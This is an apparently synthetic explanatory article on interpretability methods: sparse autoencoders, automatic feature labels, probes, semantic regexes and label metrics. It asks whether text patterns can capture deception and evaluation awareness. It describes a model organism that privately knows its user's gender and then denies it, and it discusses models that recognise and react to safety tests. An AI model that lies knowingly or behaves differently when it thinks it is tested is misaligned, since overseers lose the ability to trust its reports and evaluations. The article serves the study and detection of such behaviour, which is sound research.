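# Text-pattern explanations of language-model features, and whether they can capture deception and situational awareness

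## Background: features, labels and the concepts at issue

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and interpretability researchers try to explain its behavior from the numbers it computes internally. In one standard method, they collect the passages that most strongly activate a single component of the model and describe what those passages have in common. The result is a text-pattern explanation, which describes the component in terms of a pattern of words, syntax or topic in the input text. The method works well for a component that responds to import statements in code, for example. Researchers disagree about how well it works for concepts such as an intention to deceive or a model's awareness that someone is testing it, because these may have no characteristic wording.

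### Tokens, activations and features

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The model converts every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which revise it step by step. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. (Researchers use the same word for the strength with which a single feature responds.) In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at one layer in two steps:

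h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the activation at a full stop can depend on a sentence a thousand tokens earlier. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately.

A feature is a direction in a model's activation space, or a unit found by a sparse autoencoder, that researchers take to represent something. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model reading the token "dog", when its activations may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". If a feature is a direction φ, its strength in an activation h is roughly the projection of h onto φ, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez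 and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation, since some concepts occupy curved or multi-dimensional structures instead.

Researchers don't simply inspect the individual numbers in the list, the neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so every neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues use a demanding definition of "feature", which requires that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect how the model handles it. They warn that many of the units researchers extract may not meet the causal requirement.

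### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to pull the superposed features apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave an early version for language models that is simple enough to state in full. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list c of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from c:

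c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of those directions, each weighted by its strength. Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which penalises the network for switching many features on, and a larger α leaves fewer active. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with small models. One of these has activations of 512 numbers, so a dictionary twice that size holds 1,024 features. Later SAEs have millions of features. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150. This limits the number of active features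 without also shrinking their strengths.

The SAE is trained to rebuild activations from few parts, without reference to meaning, so a concept that matters to people may end up in one feature, in a dozen or in none. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common distortions. In splitting, a concept is divided among several features. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a general one, which then stays inactive in cases where it should activate. Because of these distortions, an inactive feature does not show that the model lacks the information, and an inactive "deception" feature is poor evidence that the model is being honest.

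### How features get their labels

An SAE produces numbered units without names, and for dictionaries of this size, another language model usually works out what each one responds to. Automatic labelling of this kind dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Researchers soon applied the procedure to SAE features.

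To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. They show the passages that activate it most strongly, called top-activating examples, to a second language model, with the activation printed beside each token. That model writes a short description of what the passages share, which becomes the label. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the label is scored by how well the predictions match the measured activations. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs about $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

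The labels vary widely in quality. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, GPT-4 labelled one "legal terms and court case references" and described another as the letter W and words beginning with it. It labelled a third "actions performed by a subject or object", but predictions from that label were slightly negatively correlated with the real activations. In the original work on neurons, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

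OpenAI's announcement of the neuron work acknowledged that the explanations describe a neuron only as a function of the input text, and leave out its effects on later processing. This limitation matters more here than the scores. A neuron active on full stops might help produce a capital letter in the next word, or it might help track the number of sentences, and the same passages would activate it in either case. OpenAI added that the techniques were still far from revealing behaviours like dishonesty. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis, and rate one that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. A better-supported label predicts activations on unseen passages, including near misses that contain the usual surface cues without the concept. Surface cues are words, phrases or formats that often accompany a concept, as "secretly" often accompanies deceit.

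### Probes, steering and AUROC

A probe is a classifier, usually a very simple one, trained on activations from labelled examples to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas an SAE is not given a property to look for. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from only 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other to get a direction, and a new prompt's probe score was the projection of its activation onto that direction. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but not that the model uses this information or that the probe has found the intended property rather than something correlated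 with it. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. They add a multiple α of the direction v to the model's activations h while it generates text, h̃ = h + αv, and observe what changes.

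Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models, two Qwen and two Olmo, towards the evaluator side of their direction, and the models mentioned being under test more often. A judge model's rating of how openly they did so rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is evidence that the direction influences what the models write, but it is not an explanation, because an added vector can disturb several features at once and a large one breaks the model. At some strengths, one of the four models returned empty answers.

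Studies of probes and other detectors usually report accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three test prompts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary prompts, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than two each. The test prompt therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, an AUROC of about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Heidari and colleagues' probes exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models they examined. AUROC is convenient for comparisons because it needs no cut-off score, but for the same reason it does not show how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off a user chooses.

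### Deception and knowing falsehood

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The definition requires a false belief in the audience and a belief and an intention in the deceiver, but it does not require words. A person can deceive by packing a suitcase where a thief will see it, or by saying something true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

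*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception in AI systems, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper distinguishes this from simpler kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs in order to influence what an opponent thinks. An observer needs to vary the circumstances to tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's, for instance by seeing whether the dog persists when its owner is plainly sceptical. The same is true of a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Its transcripts look deceptive, but Smith and colleagues think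 it is probably executing a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model makes while believing it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying this way in *Did you lie?*, and point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. To obtain clearer cases, they built model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. One of these, "Gender Secret", secretly believes that its user is female. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model uses feminine forms. When the user asks outright whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female and should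 deny it, then answers that it has no information on the subject. The translation is valuable evidence because it shows the model acting on the belief outside the denial.

Deception and knowingly saying something false overlap, but either can occur without the other. Mary deceives John without saying anything false, while an actor on stage deceives nobody even though he says many things he believes to be false. A detector that finds one may miss the other.

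Researchers can describe a model's "beliefs" and "intentions" without settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broader usage on which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. On this usage, safety depends on whether a system represents something as true or has it as a goal, since a system that represents a war as having happened differs greatly from one that has the war as its goal.

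### Situational awareness and evaluation awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. Some definitions are stricter. For instance, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) also requires that the model act on this knowledge. An example is a model that was trained to write insecure code and can describe this habit without having been trained to describe it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites that result alongside an incident in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked unprompted, during a document-retrieval exercise, that it might be in a test.

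The Claude incident is a case of evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that concerns whether the model is being tested. Safety tests are meant to predict behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Tests often contain surface cues that reveal them, such as specialised terminology, a tool for submitting answers or an unusually formal tone. A feature that responds to these cues does not necessarily represent the concept of testing.

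Evaluation awareness is harder to observe than to define. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model afterwards whether the exchange was a test does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Models also do not necessarily mention what their activations encode. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts, and the probe scores barely correlated with the judge's ratings across prompts. Either the models' activations encoded awareness that their answers did not show, or the probe picked up differences between kinds of prompt that had little to do with awareness.

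### Four meanings of "no token signature"

People who doubt text-pattern explanations often claim that deception or evaluation awareness has no token signature. This claim can mean four different things, and some would weaken text-pattern explanations more than others.

The claim that a concept has no text pattern may mean only that it has no fixed word list. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds almost exclusively to apostrophes, but the token alone is not enough to describe it, because the same dictionary contains other apostrophe features for other contexts, such as "they'll" and "don't". The feature for legal terms has no closed word list, yet "legal terms and court case references" is still a description of text. Without a word list, a keyword search fails, but a text-pattern explanation can still work.

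A concept may also have a single describable meaning that can be worded in many ways. "I have no information about that", "I couldn't tell you" and "your guess is as good as mine" share hardly any tokens, but the short label "the speaker disclaims knowledge" covers them all. The difficulty is that the top-activating examples are only a sample, and if they happen to show just two or three of the wordings, the label will describe those and be too narrow.

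In other cases the evidence is spread over a long context. Suppose an AI agent opens a file showing that sales fell in March, works on other things for several thousand tokens, and then writes "Sales rose in March." Nothing in that sentence shows that it is false. It can still be described in terms of text, as "a statement that contradicts a document earlier in the conversation", but nobody could find or check that description from an excerpt that leaves out the file.

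The hardest case is when the text is identical but the internal state differs. Asked about the user's gender, Gender Secret and the ordinary model from which Cooney and colleagues made it might both reply that they have no information. The ordinary model's reply would be true, while Gender Secret's would be a knowing falsehood. Because the replies are identical, no description of their text can distinguish them.

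Within a single model, this last case is rarer than it looks. As long as nobody alters the model's weights or steers it, the same complete input produces the same activations. Two identical sentences can then differ in internal state only if something before them differs, such as the system prompt, an earlier document, or private reasoning that the user never sees. If all of that counts as text, then in many apparent cases of identical text, the distinguishing evidence is spread over a long context.

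## Describing a feature as a text pattern

A label such as "legal terms and court case references" is open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a parking ticket counts. Some researchers have therefore tried to write feature descriptions as explicit patterns, precise enough that a program or a second reader can check any passage against them. Their results show where text patterns describe a feature well and where they begin to fail, even for features unrelated to deception or evaluation awareness.

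### Neuron to Graph

An early attempt, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), studied single neurons rather than SAE features. It used a small transformer with six layers and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. The transformer's design discourages many neurons from being active at once, which makes each one easier to interpret than usual. For every neuron, the researchers collected the 20 1,024-token passages that activate it most strongly.

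Their method first prunes these passages. It finds the token on which the neuron is most active, removes everything else, and then restores the preceding tokens one at a time, moving left, until the activation is at least half its original value. This leaves a short stretch of text that is enough to activate the neuron. The method then replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank padding token and records how far the activation falls, which shows how much that token matters.

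The remaining text contains only wordings that occurred in the passages. To cover other wordings, the method uses a helper model, DistilBERT, to generate likely substitutes for each important token, and keeps a substitute if the neuron's activation stays above half its original value. One of the resulting graphs describes a neuron that activates on "except" when any of several words comes before it.

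The method stores these sequences in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It enters them backwards, with the activating token at the top and the earlier context below it. Tokens that made no difference become wildcards. At the end of each path, it records how strongly the neuron activated, as a fraction of its maximum. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, a program looks for the current token at the top of the trie, then works back through the preceding tokens while they match a branch. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the activation recorded there, and otherwise zero.

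Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of the 20 passages and tested it on the other ten, counting the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicted. The researchers compared the graphs with two simple alternatives: a list of every token that has ever activated the neuron, and a list of exact phrases, each consisting of a token and the five before it.

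| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token list: precision | Token list: recall | Phrase list: precision | Phrase list: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
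| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs do reasonably well in the first two layers, but by the last layer more than 60% of their predicted firings are false. Foote and colleagues attribute this to early neurons tending to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones respond to more abstract concepts that many different tokens can express. Ten passages show only some of those wordings. The trie also matches exact tokens, so it can represent "any reptile" only by listing the reptiles.

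The method works best on neurons that respond to syntax, many of which respond to computer code. Foote and colleagues searched the finished graphs and found many neurons related to import statements, the lines with which a program loads code from elsewhere. One neuron in layer 2 responds to the basic form of the Python import statement and another to its counterpart in the language Go. A neuron in layer 4 responds to imports of widely used Python packages. They also found a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens when they repeat an earlier sequence, as in "ab … ab", which the phrase "a repeated sequence" describes well but no word list could capture.

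### Rules for attention features

Neuron to Graph finds patterns by changing the input and recording how the neuron responds. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived patterns from the model's weights. They trained SAEs on the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) in GPT-2 Small.

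For a given output feature u, two numbers determine how an earlier token affects it. If feature q is active on the current token and feature k on an earlier one, then:

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, and the W matrices are the head's learned weights. The attention score measures how much the current token attends to the earlier one. The value score measures whether the information from that token raises or lowers the output feature's activation.

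When the attention and value scores are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule, a pattern of two tokens with anything in between. In Friedman and colleagues' example, "Vancouver … speaks → English", an earlier "Vancouver" and the current token "speaks" raise a feature that makes "English" more likely as the next word. An absence rule arises when the earlier token has a high attention score but a negative value score. In their example, "Montreal … speaks" makes "English" less likely. A head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so attention to "Montreal" also leaves less for any "Vancouver" in the same passage. When the two kinds of rule compete, the outcome can depend on how often each word occurs, which gives a counting rule.

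GPT-2's first layer has an absence rule involving web addresses. One feature normally activates on "com" after "://". But the token "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" (a score of 0.097 against 0.079) and has a slightly negative value score, so the feature does not activate at the end of a Twitter address. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding one to four copies of a suppressing token to the front of passages that activated first-layer features. On average, each additional copy lowered the activation.

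The standard labelling method can hardly detect this kind of exception, because it relies on top-activating examples, which are by definition passages where nothing suppressed the feature. The label "ends of web addresses" would fit all of those examples but still be wrong about Twitter. Absence rules affect more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer.

Skip-gram rules alone describe more than half of the features fairly well, using about 100 rules per feature. The fit is worse in higher layers, which also need more rules. The test was also fairly easy. It compared the passages with the highest activations against random passages where the feature was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random passages seldom resemble the activating ones, so the test rarely penalises a rule for being too broad.

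A hundred rules are also a lot for a person to read. One of their features has rules that pair "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with words such as "cruise", "seat" and "sober". A person would describe the feature as "cars and driving". This description is shorter and covers wordings missing from the rules, but the reader has to know which words belong.

### Semantic regexes and the import statement

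Programmers search text with regular expressions, or regexes, which are short formulas for patterns of characters. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extended the idea to meanings, so that a formula can include a category such as "cars" without listing its members. Their language has three basic elements and four ways of modifying or combining them:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
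- A lexeme matches a word in all its grammatical forms. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches members of a category. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".
- A context restricts a pattern to a subject or setting. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".
- A sequence puts one element directly after another. `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "color blue".
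- Alternation, written with a vertical bar, accepts either of two elements. `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches both words.
- A question mark makes the preceding element optional.

Import statements in Python show how these fit together. The simplest form is the word "import" followed by the name of a module, which is a file or package of reusable code. A programmer can also load a single function from a module, or give what they load a shorter name. The following pattern covers all of these:

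```
@{:context Python code:}(
  ([:symbol from:][:field module name:])?
  [:symbol import:]
  [:field module or function name:]
  ([:symbol as:][:field short name:])?
)
```

It matches `import os`, which uses only the two required elements. It matches `import numpy as np`, which adds the optional ending, and `from math import sqrt`, which adds the optional beginning. Near misses are more informative, because each tests a different part of the pattern:

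| Text | Why the pattern does not match |
|---|---|
| "Import duties on steel rose in March", in a news article | The context is not Python code, and "duties" is not a module |
| `# import duties are charged by weight`, a comment in a Python file | The context and the word "import" are right, but "duties" is not a module |
| `import java.util.List;` | This is a genuine import statement, but in Java |
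| `importlib.import_module("numpy")` | The line loads a Python package, but it is not an import statement |

All four contain the string "import", so a keyword search that ignores capitals would accept them all. Only the line in the last row does the same job as an import statement in different words. A feature that represented "loading outside code" would respond to that line, but one for import syntax would not. An explanation based only on ordinary import statements cannot distinguish between the two features.

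The pattern also leaves out where in the statement the feature is active. In GPT-2 and similar models, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. If a document begins with the word "import", every feature has the same strength on that word whether "numpy" or "duties" comes next. A feature can distinguish the two cases only from the next token onwards. The ending "as np" therefore cannot affect a feature that is active only on "import". A full description would specify both the token the feature responds to and the text around it.

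Import statements suit this treatment because Python's rules define what counts as one. Even so, the pattern isn't purely formal, because a person or language model has to judge whether a passage fits the ordinary English phrases "Python code" and "module name". A researcher could also write `@{:context deception:}([:field statement:])`, but this pattern wouldn't specify how to judge whether a passage involves deception, which is the whole difficulty.

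### What the label scores measure

To compare patterns with ordinary labels, researchers need scores that apply to both. Several are now common, and they test different things.

Detection and fuzzing come from EleutherAI's labelling work. In detection, an evaluator model reads the label and a mix of passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and judges which ones fit the label. The score is the average of its success rates on the activating and random passages, so guessing gives 0.5. In fuzzing, the evaluator sees particular tokens highlighted and judges whether the label fits those tokens. Fuzzing is stricter because a passage about football can fit the label "football positions" even when the highlighted word is "about".

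Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed four more scores. For clarity, a model reads only the label and writes new passages to fit it. The researchers then measure whether these activate the feature more than random text does. The score is a rescaled AUROC:

clarity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

An AUROC of 0.78 therefore gives a clarity of 0.56, and guessing gives zero. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing text that an evaluator has sorted by whether it expresses the concept. Purity uses the same sorted text to measure whether the strongest activations occur only on text that expresses the concept.

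Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. The researchers switch the feature off and note the share of the model's continuations that express the concept, R₀. Then they steer with the feature at several strengths and take the largest share they obtain, R_max:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If 10% of continuations mention the concept with the feature off and 55% do at the best strength, the score is 0.5.

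A label can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under her belt", that was labelled "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the label is close to what the feature responds to in existing text. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts doesn't usually produce that idiom. They also examined neuron labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that came with simulation scores, which measure how well a label predicts activations. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

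A high detection score means that the label separates activating passages from random ones. But the label "Python code" would probably score well for a feature that responds only to import statements, since few random passages contain any Python. Clarity has the opposite weakness, because the label "import numpy" could score very well while missing every other import statement. High faithfulness means that steering with the feature can bring up the concept, but the steering strengths may be far from the feature's normal activations. Boggust and colleagues steered at up to 100 times the feature's highest recorded activation.

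A label can score well on all of these measures even if the feature responds only to a surface cue. Suppose a feature responds to "secretly" and similar words, and its label is "deception". Random passages will rarely contain either the words or the concept, so the detection score would be high. A model asked to write about deception will often use those words, so the clarity score would also be high, and strong steering might produce stories about secrets. Only near misses, such as passages that contain the words but don't involve deception, would expose the mistake. Experiments can create such passages by inserting tokens into unrelated text.

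### How semantic regexes performed

Boggust and colleagues tested their language on 100 features per layer from each of three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 Small and two, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, for the larger model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also judged them. It wrote the semantic regexes from ten top-activating examples per feature, and the stronger of two free-text methods gave it 20. The average scores were:

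| SAE and type of description | Clarity | Detection | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, free text | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small, semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B (16k), free text | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B (16k), semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B (65k), free text | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
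| Gemma-2-2B (65k), semantic regex | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Semantic regexes are about as accurate as free text on clarity, where a statistical test by Boggust and colleagues found them no more than 5% worse on all three sets. They also easily beat the older free-text method, which scored between 0.25 and 0.45 on clarity. Free text is clearly ahead on purity and faithfulness, so the paper's conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text is generous on those measures. Part of the gap may come from the evaluator, which had to learn the notation from a short definition and a few examples and sometimes misread it.

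Semantic regexes have a clearer advantage in consistency. The researchers described the same feature five times, each time from a different random sample of activating passages. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the older free-text method and 0.0% for the stronger one. Identical descriptions make it much easier to spot duplicate features. For two features in different layers of Gemma that both respond to the word "Advertisement", free text gave "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while both regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. But the regexes still differed about two-thirds of the time, and a description can be wrong even if it is the same every time.

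The notation also gives a rough measure of how complicated features are. Across 1,000 features per layer, patterns for deeper layers had more components and relied more on fields and less on lexemes. This agrees with the decline that Foote and colleagues saw in their graphs. Some of the extra length may instead come from features that respond to several unrelated things, since these also get long patterns. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature whose pattern combines "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then".

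Finally, they asked 24 AI experts from their own institution to read descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. A wider gap between the feature's activations on the two kinds of phrase indicated better understanding. Semantic regexes did at least as well as free text on 9 of the 12 features. One free-text description added that "expected to" often indicates anticipation, which misled a participant into writing a near miss about the meaning of "expected to" that activated the feature strongly. But the semantic regex `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write just "Monday", when the feature needed a full sentence. The researchers had chosen features whose descriptions were accurate in both formats, so the study compares how easily people understand the formats and gives little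 evidence of how often a good description exists.

These results are only weak evidence about features for deception or evaluation awareness. Boggust and colleagues developed the language by examining thousands of existing features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them, and adding components until the language could describe them all. They then tested it on randomly chosen features of the same general kind, but not on a separate set of safety-relevant features. Each test passage was only 32 tokens long, too short to include evidence from much earlier in a document.

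### Good scores on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) exposed a more basic limitation of the scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by applying the whole procedure to untrained models. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. One version randomised everything, and another kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training. They then trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels.

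For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For small models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it occurred. The scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests that a feature can score well because the network transforms each token consistently, which even a random network does without any useful language processing. The word "Tuesday" produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. The label "the word Tuesday" fits that feature and scores well. Heap and colleagues consider two more detailed explanations, that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in language or that they add to it, but do not choose between them.

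To separate the versions, they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took a feature's top-activating examples, added up its activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total to get shares pᵢ. The token distribution entropy is then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is split evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random versions it generally stayed lower and did not rise with depth. Most features in the random versions were therefore responding to one token or a handful. The label scores did not show this difference between the trained and random models.

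Entropy is only a rough indicator of abstraction. The noise control's features meant nothing, yet they had high entropy in every layer because they activated on random tokens. High entropy together with a good label score is more persuasive than either alone. Heap and colleagues show that a good average score can come from features that no training produced, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. A label that scores well is evidence that a feature has a describable text pattern, but showing that the model learned the concept or uses it requires further evidence.

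### Describing a feature by its effects

Some of that evidence can come from looking at how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature whose activating passages are about competition in business and finance. A label based only on those passages would miss that amplifying the feature shifted the model's output towards war. Together, the passages and the output suggest that the feature promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

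They proposed two ways to write such descriptions automatically. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W_U that the model uses at its last step to turn activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The highest entries in w are the tokens the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest are those it suppresses. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average. In both cases, a language model writes a description from the resulting list of tokens. Neither method needs a large search for passages that activate the feature.

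Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it affects. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge model read the description and three sets of text, one generated by steering with the feature and two by steering with random other features. The judge had to pick the set generated with the described feature, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

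Across thousands of features from four models, descriptions based on top-activating examples usually did better on the input test, while those based on output tokens usually did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions of Gemma-2 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

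The output methods also found inputs that activated some seemingly dead features, which had not been active anywhere in the text researchers originally searched. Prompts built from the output tokens activated 62% of the sampled dead features in the part of the model that carries information between layers, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. A single token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough.

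Output descriptions would add useful information about a concept such as deception, but they describe features only through the tokens those features promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this may fail for features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track position in a text. A feature that caused a model to give false answers might be another example. It would promote "Lyon" when the right answer is "Paris" and "1944" when the right answer is "1945", so no particular token would stand out in an average over many prompts. A feature that promotes the words "lie" and "trick" would be much easier to find, but it might have more to do with writing about deception than with deceiving.

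*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, January 2026) reads a feature's role from the weights of the SAE and the model, without example passages. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features met the paper's criteria for strongly promoting a coherent group of tokens, though the exact share depends on the thresholds. Other features help determine which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and removing these changed the predicted attention patterns far more than removing comparable features did. A feature can therefore have a definite function without a clear link to any group of words. Meng, Guo and colleagues consider explanations inferred from observed behaviour superficial, so in *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) they trained a language model to put a feature into words directly from its direction in the SAE.

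## What a text pattern can express in theory

In theory, a text pattern can describe any feature of a language model that reads only text. If its weights are fixed, the model calculates every activation from the tokens so far, so some rule must connect the text to the feature's strength, whether the feature responds to import statements or to lies. However, that rule may be impossible to write down, and it may explain nothing.

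### Some rule always exists

Call the model's weights θ and the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on. The activation at position t is then

h_t = F_θ(x₁, …, x_t)

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot affect the hidden state h_t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). A feature's strength depends only on h_t, so it is also determined by the tokens so far. A researcher could choose a cut-off and list every text on which the feature exceeds it. The list is finite because models accept texts only up to a maximum length, and joining its entries with "or" technically gives a pattern.

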